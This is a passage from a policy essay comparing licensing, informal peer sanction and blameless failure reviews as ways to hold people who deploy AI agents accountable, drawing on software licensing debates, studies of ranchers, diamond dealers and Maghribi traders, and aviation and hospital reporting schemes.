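A licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge. An IEEE committee was compiling one for software in 2002, but it had deliberately left out the special skills needed for safety-critical systems. Researchers had tested few software engineering techniques scientifically, so Knight and Leveson expected experts to disagree about what belonged in the exam.

This objection applies to licensing in any immature field, and it is the strongest one against licensing people who work with agents today. Even reasonable guesses about safe practice can turn out wrong. Many examiners would probably have given full marks to a candidate who proposed standing rules for an agent, yet Yan's participants blocked less overreach with such rules than with individual approvals. A board that licensed people for giving that answer would have been teaching them a worse way to supervise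 agents.

The PE exam was also meant to test only minimal competence. Knight and Leveson argued that the public would not accept an exam hard enough to shut many people out of a job in high demand, and that an easy one would do little for the quality of safety-critical software. They were thinking of aircraft and medical devices, which require far more than a basic grasp of programming. The argument is weaker for everyday agent deployments. Letting an agent send email when it only needs to read it is an elementary mistake that even an easy exam could teach people to avoid.

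Another flaw of the PE licence was that in most states it didn't specify a speciality. Engineers judged for themselves whether they were competent to do a job, and a board could discipline them if they judged badly. A licence specific to AI agents would be more informative, but it would also invite more trust. ACM worried that people would read any software licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable systems, which nobody could promise. A company that hired a licensed deployer might well decide it no longer needed to monitor the agent.

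The task force thought voluntary certification had most of the same problems as licensing, and software professionals had largely ignored past attempts at it. BCS members say they want certification in AI, but professionals could ignore that too.

Some opponents suspected the licensers' motives. Members of ACM's council noticed that traditional engineering was attracting fewer people than software, and thought that bodies which depended on licensing fees saw software as a growing market. In Joel on Software's *On Certification of Programmers* (2000), the programmer Joel Spolsky quoted the software consultant Tom DeMarco as writing that certification exists "for the benefit of the certifiers". Spolsky asked whether any board would have certified Shawn Fanning, who wrote the file-sharing program Napster at 18. A board probably would not have, but Napster also let millions of people copy music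 without paying for it, so an advocate of licensing could have used the same example. A board's interest in fees is a reason to check its claims carefully, but does not show that they are false.

### Malpractice suits

Knight and Leveson feared that a licence would expose software engineers to malpractice suits. American courts had consistently rejected such suits, reasoning that software engineering was not a licensed profession and so had no professional standard to breach. Licensed engineers would probably need malpractice insurance, which in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year even for someone with a good record. The task force also expected juries and insurers to take over from engineers in deciding what counts as good practice.

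By 2021, every court that had considered the question had refused to treat software developers as professionals, Bryan Choi reported in Communications of the ACM's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the judge listed features of a profession that software lacked, including long formal training, a licence, and a code of ethics with a system for disciplining members who break it. People injured by software can still sue for ordinary negligence, and the jury then asks what a reasonable person would have done.

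Choi thinks the judge's list reflects old ideas about gentlemanly occupations. He argues that an occupation deserves malpractice law if bad outcomes are inevitable, if they result from real uncertainty in the field, and if society cannot do without the service. Doctors meet all three conditions, but electricians do not because experts largely agree on how to wire a house safely. Choi argues that software developers also qualify, since even careful ones ship programs with hidden faults, and that courts could recognise them as professionals without waiting for licensing.

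His argument undercuts part of the task force's fear. Juries must defer to custom only in malpractice cases, so they already have more freedom to decide what counts as good practice for unlicensed engineers than for doctors. Knight and Leveson were also inconsistent about insurers. They worried that insurers would dictate engineering practice, but they listed pressure from the insurance industry among the alternatives to licensing that deserved study.

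In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) reached a different conclusion for AI, and for the time being favoured strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. His first reason was that he thought society did not yet depend on AI as it depends on other software, so it would lose less if the threat of lawsuits discouraged some developers. His second was that he expected deep learning experts to agree on standards more easily than other software developers had. Sharma objects that a new standard of care would change little without professional institutions and a change of culture.

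Choi was writing about the people who build and train models. His test seems to fit deployers even less well. A deployer who leaves an agent running all weekend with access to bank details has made no difficult technical judgement, so a lay jury can decide whether the deployer acted reasonably.

Any licence that came with malpractice duties would bring insurance costs. A lab could easily afford a $50,000 premium, but a two-person start-up might have to close. Supporters of licensing see exposure to lawsuits as part of its purpose, because it gives injured strangers someone to sue.

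### Research and teaching

In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, Rice computer scientists Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi feared that Texas would let only licensed engineers work as software consultants. Most leading researchers had no licence, so companies would lose access to the people with the newest ideas, and software might get worse.

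They worried even more about students. Texas made it extremely difficult to get a licence without an accredited degree in the right field, so universities would feel obliged to seek accreditation, which would give outside assessors some control over what they taught. The two professors thought accreditation had already stifled new courses in Rice's engineering departments and crowded out the humanities.

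Four years after the Texas decision, Kennedy and Vardi found that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about licensing, and former students at Texas software companies said it was basically invisible there. Kennedy and Vardi had opposed licensing from the start and were reporting impressions from a single university, but the later exam numbers support their account. They gave ACM much of the credit for the lack of effect. The Texas board went ahead without ACM, though, and most software engineers could ignore licensing because the law didn't require them to do anything.

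Neither fear came true, because the licence was too weak to cause harm. A strong licence for AI work might cause harm. Researchers find many of the dangers in agents by building and attacking them, and a broad law could make that work illegal for anyone without the right degree. Sharma's exemption for academic research would avoid this. The effect on teaching is harder to avoid, because a licence that requires an accredited course gives the accreditors power over the course. This is a real drawback because courses on agents need frequent rewriting.

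Kennedy and Vardi also argued that most independent software developers sell to corporations, which can tell a professional from a fraud and so don't need licensing to protect them. This argument works for a bank that buys an agent, but not for the bank's customers, who had no part in choosing it.

### Does licensing improve the work?

Economists have studied this in other occupations, mostly by comparing American states with different rules. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some states license and others do not, such as opticians and electricians. They measured how strict the law was by the share of workers with a licence in each state and occupation. Moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%.

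Customers did seem to value licensed work more, which suggests some gain in quality. But the gain offset only about 80% of the rise in price, and workers did not recover the full cost of their extra training. Overall, licensing destroyed about 12% of the value that workers and customers get from the occupation, and workers bore 70% of that loss. People already in the occupation often escape the loss because new laws tend to exempt them from the training, which fits DeMarco's suspicion about who wants such laws.

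Two features of the study limit how far it applies to agents. Kleiner and Soltas assume that nobody outside the transaction gets hurt, and they acknowledge that risks to passers-by might justify licensing construction workers. Harm to outsiders is the main reason to restrain people who deploy agents. Their estimates also come from occupations that some states license and others don't. Extrapolating to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, they found that a licence raised what customers would pay by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile.

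*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) had more direct measures of quality. It studied over a million requests on a website where Americans hire plumbers, painters and other home-improvement workers. Workers could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge after verifying it, typically about six days later. Because that delay was close to random, the researchers could compare the same workers just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to their chances of being hired, whereas a first customer review improved those chances immediately.

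The researchers then scored each state's rules by fees, exams, required experience and similar burdens. Customers paid 3.2% more where rules were one standard deviation stricter, which is roughly the gap between an average set of rules and Rhode Island's for plumbers. They were no more likely to use the site again or to leave a five-star review, and the estimate for reviews is precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point. Farronato and colleagues warn, however, that ratings would probably miss rare disasters, faults that appear years later and harm to people other than the customer, all of which a careless agent deployment can cause.

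Studies that measure health avoid some of that weakness. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, by Kleiner and Kudrle, compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up under different states' rules for dentists. It found that tougher licensing raised prices and did not improve dental health. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, by Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), studied American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing did reduce deaths among mothers, by 7% to 8%.

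The two results are compatible. All the dentists had licences, so Kleiner and Kudrle measured the effect of making an existing requirement stricter. The midwifery laws introduced a new requirement, which is closer to the situation with agents now. Doctors by then also knew that clean hands and instruments prevented infection, so midwives could be taught something useful. The midwifery laws are the best evidence that a basic licence can save lives, but they do not show that one would work before experts agree on what makes an agent safe.

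None of these studies measured whether licensed engineers build safer things. Hur and colleagues did study engineers, but they looked at pay and hours, where they found small effects.

Reviews might partly replace licences. In the published version of the home-improvement study, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes. But only a plumber's customers write the plumber's reviews. A stranger who gets a false invoice from someone's agent isn't a customer and has nowhere to leave a rating, so other people in the field would have to give a careless deployer a bad reputation.

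## The case for informal sanction by peers

A stranger who gets a false invoice from someone's AI agent has little power over the deployer, but the deployer's peers may have more. Supporters of informal sanction can point to groups whose members have held each other to shared rules and rarely gone to court.

### Ranchers, diamond dealers and irrigators

In Shasta County, northern California, cattle often wander onto other people's land. The county's elected board can "close the range" in an area, which makes cattle owners liable for any damage their animals do there. Elsewhere, they owe nothing for accidental trespass on unfenced land. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, reports that this legal difference had no effect on how neighbours settled their disputes. Almost everyone believed owners were responsible for their animals, regardless of the law. When a neighbour telephoned about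 a stray, a good rancher fetched it quickly and apologised. In most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

People put up with minor damage because they expected their own animals to stray sometimes. They also kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to a rancher's cattle. He turned down the rancher's offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred that the rancher owe him.

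Neighbours who caused repeated trouble faced gossip first. One resident spread word that a rancher had been rude when collecting his cattle, and the rancher apologised. If gossip failed, victims might drive the animals somewhere inconvenient, threaten to shoot them or actually shoot them. Six landowners told Ellickson they had made such threats, and he considers fear of physical retaliation one of the main reasons people in the county behave well.

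This weakens the comparison with software, where peers cannot lawfully make a threat as frightening. They can block an agent's account, but its deployer can open another. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's work on the county, also raises some doubt about the rest of his account, objecting that he did not document the processes of coordination his argument depends on. His finding that lawsuits were rare is better supported, because he checked court records and spoke to the clerks.

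Diamond dealers often risk large sums on a spoken promise. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes New York's Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Members had to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel anyone who went to court instead. They filed about 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 reached a judgment. The club kept the judgment secret if the loser paid promptly, but after ten working days without payment, it posted the loser's photograph in its rooms and informed the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation.

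The secrecy gave dealers a reason to pay, since paying could still save their reputations. Critics who immediately name a careless deployer online remove that incentive. They could preserve it by first messaging the deployer privately and setting a deadline for fixing the agent.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar restraint among people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Groups that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions, which start very low and get heavier if someone keeps breaking the rules. Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* also describes a comparison of irrigation systems in Nepal, which researchers later extended to 229 systems. Systems run by farmers generally produced more rice, shared water more fairly and stayed in better repair than those run by the government. The farmers appointed monitors and penalised rule-breakers.

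Ostrom's design principles, drawn from long-lived groups, include graduated sanctions, clear boundaries, monitoring, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. A review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the principles. This is good evidence for the principles as a whole, but it does not show how much graduated sanctions contribute by themselves.

### Did the Maghribi traders manage without courts?

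The best-known and most disputed historical example is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They often entrusted goods to another trader in a distant port, who could report a falsely low price and keep the difference. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that a "coalition" of merchants discouraged this because news of cheating spread through the group, and a trader who cheated one merchant could expect to lose business with the others.

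*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) uses self-interest to explain why merchants who had lost nothing would turn away a useful trader who had cheated someone else. If merchants expect each other to avoid known cheats, a known cheat has little future business to lose and is more likely to cheat again. Each merchant therefore does better to hire someone else, and nobody needs to punish those who break the boycott. But if merchants expect only the victim's friends to react, the cheat still has plenty of business to protect and is no riskier to hire than anyone else. Either expectation can sustain itself, so the same group, exchanging the same letters, might punish cheats or ignore them.

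Greif's evidence includes the letters of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement. Abūn complained that a former business contact was ashamed to receive his letters, and later that nobody would go into partnership with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network. The case suggests that reputation mattered among these traders, but also that an accusation could keep damaging a trader's business after he had been cleared.

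Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, rejected Greif's account. They argued that none of his examples showed a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with people who handled their goods abroad. Greif replied that he had always acknowledged the courts, and that his critics had misread several letters. In an earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, he calculated that less than 1% of the surviving documents' content concerned legal activity. That figure is weaker evidence for his account than it seems, because most of the documents are letters, and the possibility of a lawsuit could have kept traders honest without anyone writing about it.

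Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, took a position between the two. She accepted that the business community used reputation to enforce agreements, but in a rather different way than Greif proposed. Goold (2017), in *HLS Private Law Workshop; Lisa Bernstein, Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (Again)*, describes a draft paper in which Bernstein made another attempt to rescue Greif's main claim. She argued that a boycott by the whole group was unnecessary, because traders had enough to fear if news of their cheating reached the people they personally dealt with. She also noticed that the evidence was biased, because most of the letters went to two very influential merchants in Fustat, now part of Cairo, whom few traders would have dared to cheat. Smaller merchants may have had less protection.

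Reputation probably restrained the Maghribi traders, but the evidence doesn't show that it worked alone. The diamond dealers could also rely on the law. A New York court could confirm an arbitration award, and a member who forced the winner to go to court owed an extra 15% for legal costs. These cases suggest that groups can settle most of their disputes without law, but not that they can do without it altogether.

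Bernstein's point about networks also supports using peer sanctions on people who deploy agents. Reputation could restrain Marta, the engineer whose agent sent out tenants' bank details, if the dozen people most likely to hire or recommend her heard what had happened, even if few others did.

### What the groups had in common

In all these groups, people could see the harm and find out who caused it. They broadly agreed that it was wrong, and the person responsible needed something from them. The table compares three of the groups with people who deploy agents.

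| Group | How people see the harm | How they know who caused it | Why they agree it was wrong | What exclusion costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shasta County ranchers | The cattle are in their field | Brands on the animals | Shared belief that owners answer for their animals | Good name among lifelong neighbours |
| Diamond dealers | A payment does not arrive | They made the deal in person or through a broker | Trade rules and elected arbitrators | Access to the exchanges |
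| Maghribi traders | Witnesses in the market and letters from other ports | The merchant chose the trader | Shared ideas of proper conduct | Business with other merchants |
| People who deploy agents | Often only the victim sees it | Often nobody knows | Few settled rules | Anything from nothing to a career |

Attribution is the clearest difference. A rancher who finds a strange cow can read its brand and call the owner, but an agent's email doesn't have to identify its deployer. Peers are also likely to misidentify the deployer, because one person can run an agent under another's name.

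The diamond club had a remedy for mistaken accusations. When a dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it, the arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity. Someone who wrongly blames a programmer for an agent's behaviour may face a libel suit, but programmers have no tribunal of their own that could settle the matter within days.

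Agreement may be easier to reach than the table suggests. Licensing requires experts to agree in advance on what a competent deployer should know, while peers only have to judge the case before them. Few engineers would defend sending forty people a spreadsheet of bank details, but they would find it harder to agree about an agent that ran unwatched all weekend and did no damage. Peer sanction is therefore likely to punish harmful outcomes more reliably than reckless decisions that happen to cause no harm. By contrast, the Missouri board could have disciplined the Hyatt engineers even if the walkways had held.

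Exclusion can fail when its target doesn't care what the group thinks or wants nothing from it. Frank Ellis, a large rancher in Shasta County, didn't care what his neighbours thought of him. When gossip had no effect, they complained to the county's cattlemen's association, expecting him to value the opinion of other big ranchers, but he didn't care about that either. One neighbour eventually sued and settled for $400, which Ellis's insurance company paid. Owen, the retired accountant with an agent at home, would be just as hard for software engineers to influence, because he wants nothing from them.

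In the early 1980s the diamond club expelled Martin Rapaport, who published a price list that many members disliked. The official reason was that he had insulted the trade in the press. Rapaport challenged the expulsion in court, and federal competition officials investigated the club but later dropped the case. The club readmitted him, and by 1992 he sat on its board of arbitrators. Bernstein points out that he had not broken any contracts, so other dealers had no business reason to avoid him. Similarly, a programmer whose risky agent impresses employers could keep finding work despite his peers' disapproval.

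Peer sanction can work even when a trade is large and dispersed. The diamond trade began among Orthodox Jews who often knew each other's families. By 1992 its federation had twenty exchanges, many of them in Asia, and the trade relied increasingly on technology to spread information about dealers. Bernstein thinks a close community may be necessary to start such a system but not to keep it going. Software developers are starting from a much looser community, although some have years of public work under a single name.

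### When would a sanction deter?

Bernstein describes reputation as a bond that a diamond dealer posts with every deal. The bond is worth the future profit that the dealer would lose by breaking a promise, less whatever the dealer could make up elsewhere. A dealer profits from breaking a promise when the immediate gain exceeds that loss. Dealers usually sell the largest stones at public auction, partly to remove this temptation.

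The same reasoning applies to a risky agent, with two changes. The deployer might escape the penalty, and notoriety might bring a reward. A deployer who cares only about costs and benefits will hold back if

**v × i × a × S > b + r × W**

where:

- **v** is the chance that someone sees the harm;
- **i** is the chance that people then attribute it to the deployer;
- **a** is the chance that peers then agree it was wrong and act;
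- **S** is the cost of their sanction to the deployer;
- **b** is the deployer's private benefit from taking the risk, such as time saved;
- **r** is the chance that notoriety brings an offer, such as a job;
- **W** is the value of that offer.

The first three chances multiply because peers can impose a sanction only if all three things happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 0.5, i is 0.4 and a is 0.5, so the chance of a sanction is 10%. If the sanction would cost the deployer $200,000 in lost work, the expected cost is $20,000. The deployer also saves $5,000 and has a 1% chance of an offer worth $1 million, for an expected gain of $15,000. The sanction narrowly deters the deployer because the expected cost exceeds the expected gain by $5,000.

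Halving i to 0.2 reduces the expected sanction to $10,000, which makes the risk worth taking for the deployer. Doubling r to 2% does the same by raising the expected benefit to $25,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the deployer takes the risk if i is below 0.3 or r is above 1.5%. A 1% chance of a job is worth twice as much here as the time the agent saves. Whether AI labs actually make such offers is an empirical question.

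Attribution can also benefit the deployer. Halving i but not r makes sense if the deployer can hide from victims but privately claim credit with an employer. If employers find out only when everyone else does, halving i also halves r, and both sides of the inequality equal $10,000.

In that case, better attribution raises the chance of a job offer as well as the chance of a sanction. In the example, people see the harm and identify the deployer 20% of the time, so a 1% overall chance of an offer means a 5% chance once the deployer is identified. Being identified then brings an expected penalty of $100,000 and an expected reward of $50,000, so publicity deters. If peers acted only a fifth of the time, the expected penalty would drop to $40,000, and being identified would benefit the deployer on average.

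Official penalties also lose their force when detection is unlikely. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Colombian villagers who depended on local forests decided, for money, how much time to spend harvesting. In five villages, people could discuss the problem face to face. In five others, the experimenters imposed a limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty that the other players never learned about. Villagers under the limit harvested more than those who had no rule but could talk. A licensing law that officials rarely enforced might work no better than that limit. But these were small groups of neighbours meeting in person, which favours talk.

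### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality leaves out conscience. One Shasta County rancher whose cattle had destroyed a neighbour's corn insisted on paying for it because he "felt responsible", though the neighbour was reluctant to take the money. Some deployers will likewise restrict an agent even when carelessness would be profitable.

Many careless people also don't weigh the possible sanction before they act. A larger S would not have deterred Marta if she never imagined that the agent could email the wrong people. She needed information, which a colleague could have given her even without any power to punish her. Peers may do more good by pointing out dangers than by threatening anyone's career.

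People who do calculate the odds act on their own guesses. A deployer who wrongly believes that nobody can trace an agent will take the risk even if i is high. Peers therefore need to make their sanctions known before they can expect much deterrence.

The inequality also has no term for harm to other people. Peers might deter someone from a useful, low-risk experiment, yet fail to stop a far more dangerous deployment that promises a bigger reward. Graduated sanctions partly address this if penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence as well as with repetition. The inequality also leaves out lawsuits and employers' penalties, which would add to its left-hand side.

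### Do people pay to punish?

Criticising a colleague takes time and may make an enemy, so the value of peer sanction depends partly on whether people will punish someone at a loss to themselves. Economists have tested this with games in which players contribute to a shared pot. Suppose four players have $20 each, and every dollar put in the pot becomes $1.60, which all four share equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets only 40 cents back, so each does better by keeping the money and taking a share of what the others put in. Yet if all four put in everything, each ends up with $32.

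The experimenters then let players pay to reduce another player's earnings. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily, even though it cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them.

In a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players punished free riders even though they could not expect better treatment from them later. As Elster (2005) explains, subjects in such experiments may play many times but know they will not face the same partners again, so if punishment makes a free rider more generous, only strangers benefit. The players apparently punished out of anger. Cooperation flourished when they could punish and broke down when they could not.

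Ostrom and two colleagues found a less encouraging result in a game where eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that became less productive as the group put more into it. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put 64 tokens into the resource, although they would all have earned considerably more by holding the total to 36. At first, players put in even more than predicted. When the experimenters let them pay a fee to fine each other, they used the resource less, but they fined each other so often that the cost outweighed the gain.

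In a few cases, players who had been fined apparently took revenge by fining players who had shown restraint. Someone who objects to a careless deployment may face similar retaliation, especially if the deployer has many followers. But groups that first discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return after subtracting the fines. These groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so their choice of fines may not explain the whole result. Still, the results suggest that programmers would do better to agree on penalties in advance than to leave each angry person to decide.

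These experiments made punishment easier than it would be in the field. Players didn't have to investigate who was free riding, and they could punish in seconds without writing anything in public.

### Why peers leave the punishing to others

Punishment is itself a contribution to a shared pot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that exposing a careless deployer would cost one programmer $500 in time and trouble and prevent $20,000 of harm spread evenly across 1,000 people, including the programmer. The group would gain $19,500, but the programmer would give up $500 to save $20. Everyone would therefore want the deployer exposed but prefer that someone else do it.

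Experiments show that some people will act anyway, but groups that last don't rely on anger alone. Diamond dealers elected arbitrators, and their club took on the unpleasant job of displaying a defaulter's photograph. Farmers in Nepal created positions for monitors. Volunteers who run open-source projects could similarly assign named people to investigate complaints about agents.

Greif's merchants had the easiest sanction to carry out, because they only had to hire someone else. Refusing to work with a careless deployer is also much easier than denouncing one. But the merchants avoided cheats because they would have been the next victims, and the ranchers and diamond dealers were protecting themselves too. When an AI agent's victims are strangers, peers have much less reason to act. An employer might even profit from someone who works fast by letting agents run unchecked, as long as the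 damage falls on people outside the company.

Peer sanction should therefore work best where an agent's mistakes harm the deployer's own colleagues. The volunteers who maintain an open-source project have to handle whatever an agent submits, and they can refuse further work from its deployer. If an agent leaks tenants' bank details, the tenants can't withhold anything that the software engineer who deployed it needs.

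## The case for reviewing failures without blame

Peer sanctions, like lawsuits and licensing boards, give someone who caused an accident a reason to keep quiet about it. If Marta expects her colleagues to shun her over the leaked bank details, she may tell them that the agent malfunctioned and leave out that she had turned off the approval prompts. Her colleagues then wouldn't learn how to avoid the same mistake. Supporters of blameless review think this loss usually outweighs any extra care that punishment encourages.

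### How punishment hides causes

Sidney Dekker, who studied aviation safety at Lund University, argues in *Just culture* (2008) that the threat of prosecution stops people from reporting errors without preventing the errors. He cites a 50% fall in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over a near miss. After a 1995 crash in New Zealand killed four people, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recorder and charged the surviving pilots with manslaughter. Other pilots then began disabling the recorders on their own flights. Both cases involve criminal charges, which frighten people far more than a colleague's criticism does.

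John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, described a similar pattern among programmers in Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, an essay he first published in 2012. When a manager punishes an engineer for an outage, other engineers trust managers less and start leaving out details that could get them into trouble. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, and engineers hear less about hidden faults, so more things break and managers punish more people.

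The case for reviewing failures without blame depends on whether reports help builders fix the cause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fault in a popular agent tool causes 100 accidents a year, deployers report 40 of them, and each report has a 5% chance of leading the builder to the fault. The builder then has about an 87% chance of finding it, which leaves an expected 13 accidents the next year. Now suppose that punishment makes deployers careful enough to prevent 10 accidents but halves the number of reports. The builder's chance falls to 64%, and the expected number of accidents rises to 32. But if the accidents come from carelessness that no builder can fix, reports prevent nothing, while punishment reduces accidents from 100 to 90.

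### A blameless review, step by step

Software teams call a blameless review a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's book on keeping large services running, describes its procedure, and Allspaw's essay explains how to question the people involved. Marta's company could combine the two like this:

1. Before anything goes wrong, managers decide which events require a review. Google's list includes any loss of data, and anyone affected can ask for a review of something that is not on it.
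2. After the leak, Marta writes down what she did and when, what she saw happen, what she had expected and what she had assumed. Her managers promise not to punish her for this account.
3. Reviewers ask why her choices made sense to her at the time. "Marta was careless" is what Allspaw calls a first story. The second story might be that the prompts interrupted her every few seconds and that nobody had told her the mailbox contained bank details.
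4. The team lists repairs and decides how urgent each one is. It might move the bank details and remove the agent's permission to send attachments.
5. Senior engineers who read the draft check whether it covers all the damage, goes deep enough into the causes and gives the repairs the right priority.
6. The company circulates the review and files it where other teams can find it.

Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces Google's invented example, in which a search service for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes after someone discovers a new sonnet. The example lists a surge in traffic and a flaw in how the software handled failed searches as root causes, but no engineer's mistake.

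Allspaw insists that engineers are still "on the hook", because the person who made the error has to help prevent the next one. Google sometimes goes further and rewards candour. In 2014 one of its engineers told a company meeting how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. Colleagues gave him two small bonuses, and thousands of them applauded. Google says its reviews have led to fewer outages but gives no figures.

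### Aviation's confidential reports

Software teams borrowed the idea of reviewing failures without blame from hospitals and aviation. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme after a 1974 airline crash revealed how little safety information people in American aviation shared. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so it asked NASA, which can do neither, to receive the reports. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* has run since 1976 and has collected more than two million reports.

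A pilot's name goes on a strip attached to the form. NASA stamps the strip, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy, then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can produce the receipt. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot:

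- broke the rule inadvertently;
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or reveal a lack of competence;
- has no other violation on record from the previous five years;
- sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

A scheme for AI agents with the same rule about accidents would protect a deployer whose agent nearly leaked bank details, but probably not Marta, whose agent did leak them.

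### Honest error and recklessness

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist Reason (1997) argued for a "just culture", in which people can safely report honest errors but know that some behaviour will still bring punishment. He considered a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, though he guessed that 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

A reckless person takes a deliberate and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent one fails to foresee a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. To tell these from honest error, Reason asks whether the person intended the harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a safety procedure. If the person did break a procedure, he asks whether it was available, workable, clear and correct. Someone who deliberately ignored a good procedure may have been reckless, but someone who broke an unworkable one to get the job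 done probably was not.

If these questions do not settle the matter, Reason turns to Neil Johnston's substitution test. The investigator imagines another person with similar training and experience in the same situation, knowing only what the first person knew. If that person would probably have done the same, blame is inappropriate. If not, poor training may explain the error. If the training was adequate, the first person may have been negligent.

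Reason and a colleague later added a foresight test, which Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) recommends using first. The test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a dangerous mistake more likely. Examples include working while drunk and using equipment known to be substandard.

The foresight test counts against Marta, since an average engineer would see that an agent sending email without approval is more likely to send the wrong thing. But the substitution test favours her. Users of Claude Code often bypass approval prompts too, so many engineers in her place would have done the same. She was probably not reckless, unless her company had a clear and workable rule against turning the prompts off.

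Dekker objects that questions like these do not settle which conduct is acceptable, because somebody still has to judge what was "workable" or "reasonable". He thinks it matters more who that judge is. Prosecutors may not understand the work, a regulator may want to hide its own failures, and a professional board may sacrifice a member to protect the profession's reputation. James Reason suggests a jury of peers. Dekker is right that the choice of judge matters, but any judge would decide some cases the same way, such as that of a pilot who flies drunk. Doubtful cases are more common with AI agents because deployers have few settled procedures to follow or break.

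### Do people report more when they fear less?

Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher, found more drug errors in hospital units with good leaders, the opposite of what she had expected. As Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts, her 1996 study covered eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also surveyed the staff, and 159 of 289 replied.

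Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Edmondson concluded that staff in these units were more willing to report errors. Her best evidence came from separating the errors by how investigators had found them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, a correlation that could easily be chance with so few units.

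A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Managers in the more open units talked with staff about their own mistakes, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

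Edmondson studied only eight units. On the survey question closest to the argument about blame, units where staff said that people did not hold mistakes against them had somewhat more detected errors, but the correlation of 0.44 was not statistically significant. Edmondson also could not tell how many errors each unit really made, so her study cannot show that openness protected patients.

Reporting rose much more in Denmark. Under a law proposed in 2002, air traffic controllers who report an incident within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and discipline, except after accidents, sabotage or drug abuse. Global Aviation Information Network records a rise from 15 to 980 reports in a year. That figure exaggerates the effect, because reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, and most of the increase came from other kinds of event. The law also made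 it an offence not to report, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the immunity and how much from the new duty.

It is harder to establish whether more reports lead to fewer accidents. British Airways promised not to discipline staff who reported incidents, except in rare cases where no reasonably prudent employee would have taken the risk. Reason notes that reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number rated as high or severe risk fell by two-thirds in two years. But the airline did the rating itself, and there was no comparison group. In a Swedish study of workplace accidents, workers suggested more safety improvements after a reporting scheme began, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, researchers trained people to recognise dangerous incidents. Injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

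### Can a blameless review shelter the careless?

Google tells its reviewers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and "did the right thing with the information they had". That assumption is sometimes false. Reviewers of the Hyatt collapse who started from it might have explained how the drawings passed from one firm to another but missed the indifference for which two engineers lost their licences.

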